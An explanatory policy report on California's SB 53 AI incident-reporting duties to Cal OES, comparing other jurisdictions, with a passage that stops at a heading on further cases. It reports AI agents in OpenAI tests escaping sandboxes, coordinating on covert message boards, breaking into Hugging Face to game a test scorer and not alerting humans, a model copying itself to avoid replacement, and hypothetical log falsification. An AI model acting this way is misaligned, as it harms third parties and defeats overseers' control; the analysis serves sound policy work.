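# Critical Safety Incidents in Frontier AI and How State Emergency Agencies Can Plan for Them

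## Why would an emergency-management agency deal with AI failures?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the companies that build the most powerful AI models to report certain serious failures to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The law behind this requirement, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53), defines four kinds of reportable failure, or "critical safety incident", most of which involve actual death, injury or large-scale damage.

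Most of Cal OES's work has nothing to do with AI. The case for sending it these reports depends mainly on what it does after something goes wrong, and much less on any ability to judge what failed inside a model.

### Models, agents and the ways they cause harm

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data so that people can use it for many tasks, such as analysing text, writing and reviewing software, and working through technical problems. Frontier models are the most advanced foundation models. SB 53 defines them as those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and a "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. In *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a paper for an August 2026 hearing, the California Assembly Committee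 on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as developers of the leading systems.

Many of these models now work as agents. An agent takes a broad objective from its user, drafts a plan, gathers information, uses other software, writes and runs code, and revises the plan as results come in, all with limited human supervision. This matters a great deal to emergency planners because an agent can act directly on other people's computers, whereas a chatbot only answers one prompt at a time, and a dangerous answer does no harm until a person acts on it.

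The committee's *SB 53* (September 2025), an analysis for legislators about to vote on the bill, uses a classification of risks from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by nearly 100 experts. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. The analysis gives the example of an MIT classroom exercise in which students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and obtained protocols for making them. In a malfunction, the model causes harm that the user didn't intend. A harmless illustration is a program trained on a boat-racing game that learned to drive in circles, ram other boats and catch fire because this scored more points than finishing the race.

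Loss of control is the extreme form of malfunction, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. In September 2025, the committee's staff had evidence of this only from research settings. In one experiment, a model due for replacement copied its own code onto the computer meant for its successor. The staff noted that experts disagreed considerably about how much such results mattered. Less than a year later, OpenAI models broke out of a company test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) in September 2026, he cited recent events of both kinds: apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents working, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols.

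Misuse, ordinary malfunction, and loss of control call for different responders. In a case of misuse, the police can look for the person responsible, and the developer can close that person's account. After an ordinary malfunction, the developer can usually withdraw the product. In a loss of control, there may be no suspect, and the developer may also be unable to stop the system. But any of the three could leave a hospital without power or a county without water, and the state's emergency managers would then need to respond whatever the cause.

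### What Cal OES does

A state emergency-management agency mostly coordinates resources that belong to others. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) described Cal OES as the state's "leadership hub" in major emergencies. The agency directs and coordinates local, state and federal resources, including the mutual aid that jurisdictions lend one another. Between disasters, it helps cities and counties plan and train. During a disaster, it runs the State Operations Center, which brings together representatives of the agencies involved, and helps local authorities warn the public. If California runs short of resources, Cal OES can call on other states through a 1996 compact, which requires the borrowing state to repay the lender later. It also obtains help from the Federal Emergency Management Agency on the state's behalf.

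The Governor's proposed 2026-27 budget gave the agency $3 billion and 1,914 positions. Most of that money, about $2.4 billion, was for handling grants and disaster funding, as were about 641 of the positions. Emergency management services, which most people would think of as the agency's job, accounted for $271 million and 533 positions. Public safety communications, which includes the 911 system, accounted for $306 million and 257 positions.

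Cal OES has nine divisions:

- Response Operations
- Recovery
- Planning, Preparedness, and Prevention
- Logistics Management
- Public Safety Communications
- Homeland Security
- Policy and Administration
- Office of the Director
- Seismic Safety Commission

Earthquakes, then, have a commission to themselves. AI reports go to one unit within Homeland Security.

Emergency-management agencies rarely have their own technical expertise in a hazard. Cal OES relies on the state's fire department in a wildfire and on its public health department in an epidemic. California's government has no obvious equivalent for frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, notes that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise. The state would therefore depend for technical advice on the company whose product had failed, which is awkward but not unique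 to AI.

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC) receives the reports. It is part of the agency's Homeland Security Directorate, according to Tom Osborne's legislative testimony, which CalMatters transcribed. Under section 8586.5 of the California Government Code, its main mission is to reduce the likelihood and severity of cyber incidents that could damage the state's economy, critical infrastructure or computer networks. It warns public bodies and private partners of attacks, assesses risks to infrastructure, and has a Cyber Incident Response Team that leads detection and response across the state. The statute names sixteen member organisations, including the Attorney General's office, the FBI, the Coast Guard and the University of California. None specialises in AI, although the director of Cal OES may add members.

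Cal OES, the Department of Technology, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol form the core of the centre. For 2023-24 they jointly asked for $28.7 million a year and 17 positions in Cal OES's budget request *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which came with a list of ten gaps in what the centre could do. Cal OES reviewed progress on those gaps in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025). It wrote that the centre had only partly understood which networks and systems the state contained, and had therefore relied on outside organisations to report incidents voluntarily and mostly reacted to attacks after they happened. Other gaps were in the centre's capacity to handle a surge of incidents and to analyse intelligence. Cal OES reported progress on all ten gaps but said that most needed a revised approach.

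For the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), SB 53 fills a small part of the first gap by legally requiring companies to report one narrow class of event. Developers and members of the public file reports through a portal on the center's Cal OES page, where large developers also submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of frontier models.

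The centre's AI work has since grown, mainly in network defence. In August 2026, Newsom ordered an AI Cyber Defense Program inside Cal-CSIC to find vulnerabilities, harden networks and respond to incidents with the help of AI, according to the Governor's office (*Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program*, 2026). This should help against any kind of intruder, but working out why a model has escaped its developer's controls, or whether it will do so again, takes a different skill.

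Federal help with cyber incidents is shrinking. The Governor's office pointed to a proposed cut of about 30% to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Federal funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had monitored state and local government networks for free, ended in late 2025. Cal OES now pays for California's public bodies to enrol in the center.

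### Plans, annexes, playbooks and the chain of command

Emergency managers work from documents at three levels of detail. An emergency operations plan is a government's standing plan for who does what in any disaster, including who takes charge, who opens the operations centre and how a county asks the state for help. An annex adds details for one hazard, such as earthquakes, or one function, such as mass sheltering. A playbook is shorter and lists the triggers, decisions, roles and steps for a single kind of incident, so that the officer on duty can act without reading the whole plan.

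A separate 2025 law, AB 979, already requires Cal-CSIC to write a similar AI document, the California Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. The Governor's budget proposed two positions and $717,000 for it in the first year. The title suggests that the playbook will address cooperation on cybersecurity, which only partly overlaps with loss of control.

The incident command system governs how people work together once a response begins. California's fire services developed it after the wildfires of 1970, when departments with different command structures and radio vocabulary struggled to fight the same fires. The system has one chain of command and a fixed set of functions: command, operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. A small incident may need only a commander. As an incident grows, the commander assigns people to the other functions. If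 several agencies have legal responsibility, their leaders can form a unified command with a single set of objectives. California uses the same structure at every level, from field crews to the state.

An AI incident would fit this structure. If an AI agent disabled a water utility's control system, the operations section would include the engineers restoring the plant and the teams distributing bottled water. The logistics section would obtain pumps and trucks. The developer's staff would serve as technical specialists, as chemists and dam engineers already do. The police would join the unified command if there were a crime to investigate.

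Under the principle of "all-hazards" planning, a government should prepare for consequences (no power, no water, many casualties) whatever causes them. The same generators, shelters and ambulances serve after a storm or a cyberattack, and no state can afford a separate response system for every possible cause. For example, the Governor's office cited a federal warning about a suspected Iran-linked cyber operation that affected more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota. If an AI agent had done the same thing without a government behind it, residents would have had the same need for water.

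Section 11549.65 of the California Government Code already directs Cal OES, the state's emergency-management agency, to analyse, as appropriate, the threats that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could lead to mass casualties. Cal OES must give the analysis to the Governor.

The all-hazards approach is weaker when the cause of the emergency is still active. An earthquake's main shock is over before the response starts, but an AI agent running on computers that nobody has yet located may continue to do damage. The commander has to decide whether to disconnect networks that hospitals and utilities need. A general plan specifies who may make that decision but does not provide the facts needed to make it, which is the main reason to write an annex or playbook specifically for AI.

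### How the reports came to Cal OES

The legislature considered other agencies before Cal OES. In 2024 it passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have created a specialist Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency. Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, which had no board. The committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (July 2025), describes a reporting system under the Attorney General, who would receive and review incident reports, update the definition of covered companies by regulation, and sue violators.

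Amendments dated 5 September 2025 made Cal OES the recipient of the incident reports. The staff analysis for the committee's 11 September hearing lists many ways the bill's author had narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, but gives no reason for this change. Cal OES already had Cal-CSIC and a duty to study AI threats to infrastructure. Either could explain the choice, but the committee cited neither. The Attorney General would continue to receive reports from whistleblowers inside the companies.

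The move put the reports with a coordinator instead of a law-enforcement office. Cal OES can convene agencies, issue warnings and ask for outside help, and it may pass reports to other parts of government. But the committee's staff did not regard it as the first responder. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The staff explained that law enforcement is able to respond quickly "in ways OES may not be", and gave the example of a developer who discovers that its model has helped someone make a bioweapon.

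Ziosi and her co-authors say SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, a purpose closer to record-keeping than to disaster response. The first budget request fits that description, since the Governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to set up the reporting channel and a confidential channel for the companies' risk summaries. In the same budget, he proposed slightly more, three positions and $668,000, to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. The bill's cost estimate had left out the SB 53 money because, the administration told the Senate's budget staff, the amendments came too late.

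Two positions are enough to run a portal and read what arrives but not to staff a response, so in a real emergency the AI reports would have to reach the rest of Cal OES quickly and in a form that its duty officers could use. Cal OES has gained some specialist knowledge by other routes. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined the agency. The volume of reports may also rise. In November 2026 the Government Operations Agency, after consulting Cal OES, recommended that California expand incident reporting. The Governor's office published the proposal in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

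## What does the law count as a critical safety incident?

SB 53 obliges frontier developers to tell Cal OES about critical safety incidents, so the definition of that term decides most of what the agency will hear. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
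- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the clause on deception concerns behaviour. The other clauses apply only after harm has occurred, so they usually don't cover a serious failure that hurts nobody.

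### Stolen weights and loss of control

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards, or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Theft of the weights is therefore serious in itself, but SB 53 requires the developer to report it only if it results in death or injury.

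It may be hard to connect a theft to a later injury. A developer that learns of a theft in March may have no way of knowing that the stolen copy helped to injure someone in another country in October. The clause does not require a human thief, so it would presumably also cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside computer, but only if this led to an injury.

The clause on loss of control covers any bodily injury, even to one person, but not property damage, however large. SB 53 does not define "loss of control" or specify whose control matters. If a customer's agent ignores the customer's command to stop, but the developer could still cut it off from the developer's servers, it is unclear whether this counts as loss of control under the law.

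### The test for catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic risk" has a long definition, and every part of it must be satisfied. The risk has to be foreseeable and material. It has to come from the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or releases a frontier model, and that activity would have to contribute materially either to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

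- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

The act excludes three sources of risk. The first is information that a model gives out but that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share value does not count towards the $1 billion, but losses of other intangible property do.

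Some of these conditions exclude events that an emergency manager would care about. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack falls outside the wording on cyberattacks, however much damage it does, because there is meaningful human supervision. A long series of thefts from thousands of victims may not be a "single incident". The word "foreseeable" is also awkward in a law about new technology, because a company could argue that a disaster nobody had expected was not a catastrophic risk.

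The clause on materialised risk also leaves open how much harm is required. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when harm on the full scale occurs. A nerve-agent attack that a model had helped to plan would then count if it killed or seriously injured 51 people, but not 20. On a looser reading, the risk materialises when the attack takes place, however many people it harms. The act calls for a liberal construction that serves its purposes, which favours the looser reading, but a company's lawyers could reasonably argue for the stricter one.

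Even the looser reading may not cover the legislative staff's example of a developer who discovers that its model has helped someone make a bioweapon. The 24-hour alert applies only to a critical safety incident. There is no harm until somebody releases the weapon, and the discovery does not clearly fit any of the four clauses. A responsible developer would surely call the police anyway, but SB 53 may not require it to.

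### Deception without harm

The deception clause is the only one that could give the state a warning before anyone is hurt. Each of its conditions narrows it.

The clause applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that openly breaks through a barrier has not obviously deceived anyone. A model that deceives a customer or another company's security staff is not covered unless it also deceives its developer. An ordinary false answer to an employee's question would not qualify, because it would not serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

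The exception for evaluations makes sense because developers build tests that tempt a model to deceive them, for instance by giving it a goal and then hinting that its overseers are about to replace it. If developers had to report every deception in these tests, the companies that tested most carefully would file the most reports. But the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so it would not seem to apply if a model deceived its monitors during a test of something else, such as its skill at hacking.

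The hardest condition to apply is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer has to judge whether the episode makes a disaster with around 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely, and SB 53 provides no baseline or method for doing so. Large developers must publish frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Those thresholds would be a natural reference point, but the act doesn't link them to this condition. The developer also holds the logs and the expertise, so in practice it makes the first judgement alone. It can only report deception it has detected, so the most successful cases are left out.

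### Four invented cases

Suppose intruders copy a frontier model's weights and offer them for sale, and the developer finds out the next day. Because the theft has not yet hurt anyone, the developer has no duty to report it to Cal OES, even though many buyers might be running the model without safeguards within a week.

Suppose a hotel uses an agent, built on a frontier model, to manage its boilers. The agent overrides the engineer's repeated attempts to stop it and raises the water temperature, scalding one guest. If this counts as loss of control, it is a critical safety incident. Oddly, the law's wording would then require a report to the state for one scalded guest, even though it doesn't require one for the theft of an entire frontier model.

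In a third case, an agent leaves the system its developer assigned to it and erases records at several payment companies, causing $800 million in losses but no injuries. The incident is not reportable, because the loss-of-control clause doesn't cover property damage and the catastrophic-risk test covers it only above $1 billion. It would be reportable if the losses were $1.1 billion. Early damage estimates can easily be off by more than $300 million, so the developer might not know for weeks whether it has to report the incident.

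In a final example, a model doing routine programming inside its developer's offices alters the monitoring logs to conceal that it has given itself wider access to the company's computers. An engineer notices and reverses the change. The model has deceived its developer outside any test and in order to defeat monitoring, so the episode counts as a critical safety incident only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Companies acting in good faith could disagree about whether it does. One might conclude that a model that falsified logs here could do so when much more was at stake, while another might call the episode a bug in a badly specified task.

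SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects staff responsible for critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but do not have to wait for an injury. In the case of the stolen weights, a security engineer might therefore be protected for disclosing something the company has no duty to report.

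That chapter also has its own, wider definition of a critical safety incident. It applies to all foundation models, and its clause on weights covers damage to or loss of property as well as injury. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't affect what companies must report to Cal OES. But it shows that the legislature had broader wording available and used it elsewhere in the same act.

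### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat in substance the four clauses, the full test for catastrophic risk and its exclusions. All four invented cases would be classified the same way in the three states, though the deadlines and the receiving agencies differ.

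New York nearly adopted a quite different definition. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "safety incident", which covered actual critical harm and also several events that only provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm. These events included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, had a very similar list. The stolen weights and the runaway agent that cost $800 million would probably both have been reportable under either bill.

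Gluck (2025), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found many similarities between the two measures when New York's was still awaiting the governor's signature. They differed greatly on incidents, but later negotiations removed that difference. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise kept several of the original provisions but took much of its wording from SB 53. Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Older descriptions of the RAISE Act are therefore unreliable on incidents.

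Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's act on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects most provisions to take effect first, followed by the duties on safety frameworks and independent audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | AI Act, with its Code of Practice |
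| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incident |
| Computing operations used in training | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 (presumption) |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers 2 August 2026 |

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three state laws and considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Because the laws share a definition, a developer can train its staff on one set of criteria for all three states. But any gap in California's wording is now a gap in all three laws, and perhaps soon in more. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and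 International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on how to regulate frontier models.

### The European definition

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the act classes as posing systemic risk, must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

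This definition is also based on harm, but it is much wider than California's. It has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and it includes harm caused indirectly. The $800 million loss would very likely qualify as serious harm to property. A hiring system that unlawfully discriminated against applicants might also count as an incident, which would matter a great deal to a regulator but give an emergency manager nothing to do. The case of the scalded hotel guest could be harder to decide in Europe than in California, because the harm to health has to be serious.

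Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for the Commission in 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the act. Its reporting commitments cover serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including the theft of its weights and the model copying out its own weights, even if no one is injured. A company that followed the code would therefore report the stolen weights in the first invented case. The act's own list of results does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so that obligation comes from the code, which Meta declined to sign.

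California's law is broader than the EU act in one respect. If a model falsifies its developer's logs but causes no breach or damage, that may not count as a serious incident under the EU act, whereas SB 53 at least has a clause for it. The EU's threshold is generally lower, though. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the break-in at Hugging Face, which California officials considered below their own threshold.

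### Harm, behaviour or near miss

A legislature can define an incident by the harm it caused, by how the AI system behaved, or by the harm it could have caused. Most of the disagreement about SB 53's definition is over how much weight to give each.

Harm is the easiest to verify because deaths, injuries and losses leave records outside the company. A state therefore has some chance of noticing when a developer fails to report. But a report of harm comes too late to warn of it. If a frontier model contributed to 60 deaths, Cal OES would almost certainly learn of the deaths from hospitals and county officials well before it received the developer's form. The form would add that an AI model was involved, which could be valuable if the model was still running.

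Defining incidents by behaviour can provide a warning, but the company holds almost all the evidence. Someone has to notice the behaviour, understand it and decide that it is dangerous. A company that monitors poorly will have little to report and may look safer than a careful competitor.

Near misses fall in between, because an event such as a break-in or an escape from a test has occurred but has not caused serious harm. Aviation has collected reports of this kind since the 1970s through a confidential system run by NASA, on the reasoning that the same errors come before both close calls and crashes. The difficulty is that someone has to judge what could have happened, and people who want to report little can nearly always find a reason why the worst was never likely. The bills that New York and California abandoned dealt with this by listing specific events and requiring evidence of increased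 risk.

One argument for a narrow definition is that large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California if they fail to report a critical safety incident. They can reasonably want criteria that their staff can apply at short notice, and an injury is much easier to recognise than an increase in risk. Another argument is that a staff as small as the one proposed for Cal OES's reporting channels may miss an important report if it has to read hundreds of trivial ones. The legislature also said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, although the computing threshold largely achieves this.

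Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied for a lighter law. The arguments for narrow criteria may still be right, but they coincide with the interests of the companies that would have to file the reports.

Those who want more reporting point mainly to the incidents that a harm threshold misses. GovAI points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent research, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had breached, and developers' own disclosures, not from mandatory reporting systems. Ziosi and her co-authors expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, and want California to ensure that government gets enough information about the serious ones. They also treat how to sort incoming reports as a separate design choice. This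 partly answers the worry about volume, because an agency can ask for more reports if it can quickly set most of them aside.

Federal officials have moved in the same direction, so far without a statute. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after the practice version of the form failed to load. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's new AI task force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process. The officials did not limit disclosure to incidents that cause injury, and nobody had been hurt in the visa incident.

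In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) propose widening a different part of the definition, the set of models it covers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. SB 53 encourages reports about models below its computing threshold but does not require them. How much computing went into training the model behind a worm matters little to someone planning the response, but the threshold is convenient for a legislature because a company can usually tell in advance whether its model will exceed it.

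The case for including at least some near misses seems stronger for an emergency agency than for a regulator, because Cal OES needs time to prepare more than it needs proof of fault. A short list of specific reportable events, such as the theft of model weights or an AI agent's unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, would give it earlier notice without asking developers to estimate the probability of catastrophe. The list would also produce some false alarms, and it is hard to guess how many because California has little experience so far.

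### The long argument over cyber incidents

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has compared this problem with the dispute over the federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). That law requires critical infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Congress set minimum criteria for a "substantial" incident and left CISA to write the full definition by regulation.

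Congress excluded near misses from CIRCIA. The law does not cover an event that imminently, but not actually, jeopardises information or information systems, so it does not require a company to report an attack that it blocks at the last moment.

CISA's proposed rule, published in April 2024, would count an incident as substantial if it led to any of the following: a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system; a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations; a disruption of the organisation's ability to do business or deliver goods and services; or unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations and cost $2.6 billion.

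Industry groups objected that this was far too broad. They argued that it would cover minor incidents and occupy security staff with paperwork while they were still fighting an attack. Some members of Congress who had supported the law agreed that CISA had gone beyond what they intended. CISA wanted a broad definition because it could not spot a campaign against many victims from a handful of reports. The agency then missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule, so companies still had no mandatory definition to follow more than three years after the law passed.

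The comparison is only partly useful. A flood of reports is much more plausible from 316,000 organisations than from the few companies that train frontier models. But each of those companies may run a very large number of agents, so a loose definition of a near miss could produce many reports from a single developer. The two cases are most alike in their use of words like "substantial" and "materially", whose meaning the two sides can dispute for years because each has a reasonable interpretation.

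California avoided the delay by putting its whole definition in the statute, which took effect three months after Newsom signed it. As a result, Cal OES cannot change the definition by regulation, and any change to its four clauses needs a new law. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must review some definitions each year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, but the review covers only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who must report.

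New York has more room to expand reporting, because its act authorises the new office in the Department of Financial Services to write rules and to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might be able to require reports of near misses without new legislation, although a developer could challenge a rule that went much beyond the statute's definition.

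## Would the 2026 AI break-ins have counted?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. These were the first real cases anyone could check against SB 53's definition. In the largest, about 700 agents from an OpenAI test attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Cal OES told legislators in August that the attack fell below the reporting threshold.

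Cal OES was clearly right about the three clauses that require harm. The deception clause is a closer call, and important evidence on it came out only after the agency had answered.

### Two months of warning signs

Most of the public evidence comes from a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, both dated 26 August 2026. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff worked inside OpenAI on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

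OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments with restricted access to other systems. The agents in this case could install software from an internal package store. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that relied on online files it could not open. It tried to get online through the package store and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a file it needed. More agents found notes there and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

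The next warnings came during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. Agents taking the test gained administrator rights over the package store on 26 June. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to the test and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents kept their access for another week, until their traffic took the store down late on 4 July.

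OpenAI then discovered how far the agents had got, took the store offline and set up a clean one. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

An emergency manager would probably examine most closely the decision of 27 June, when the responders had worked out much of what was happening and still let it continue. A trigger agreed in advance, such as a rule to stop any test in which agents cross a network boundary, would have taken that choice away from whoever was on call.

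### The break-in

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents in the later attack ran on an internal research model, according to METR. OpenAI had trained that model for persistence and collaboration, and never planned to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available with its safeguards in place.

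The test's creators estimate that 30-40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July, they found another route to the internet and built a new message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. They divided the work among themselves, and one agent issued hundreds of assignments.

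On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure. They also downloaded four private code repositories. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoting Politico, reported 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

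OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They didn't need to break in for either purpose. They had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI was not running that check. The agents therefore targeted Hugging Face partly because they were wrong about how a test was scored, which is hard to anticipate in any threat assessment.

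The models write out their reasoning as they work, and METR found passages in which they acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

### Detection, attribution and disclosure

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

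After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI found agents attacking its own research infrastructure. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and that it had come across OpenAI's package store in its investigation. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

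Identifying the operator took nine days from the break-in. At first, Hugging Face was defending itself against a system whose operator it couldn't identify, and the operator did not know that it was responsible. Hugging Face still shut the agents out, but a hospital or water utility might not have been able to. Its best hope would have been for someone to find the developer and get it to stop the agents. Only a few companies build such models, so a state agency with their phone numbers could have asked each of them on 16 July to check its systems.

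Stopping the agents at the source also took time. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in the package store. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

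### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI brought in METR while its own investigation was still under way and gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts, with the models' reasoning included. This was unusually open for an AI company, but OpenAI also set limits:

- The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and the later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure.
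- The investigators answered seven agreed questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the models' reasoning.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It wrote that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

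The investigators also had far more text than they could read in their six days on site, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. That was one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

METR's report is therefore fairly good evidence of what the agents did, but very little evidence of how well OpenAI responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but said almost nothing about organisational failures. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account for information on that subject.

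### Anthropic, Meta and a German website

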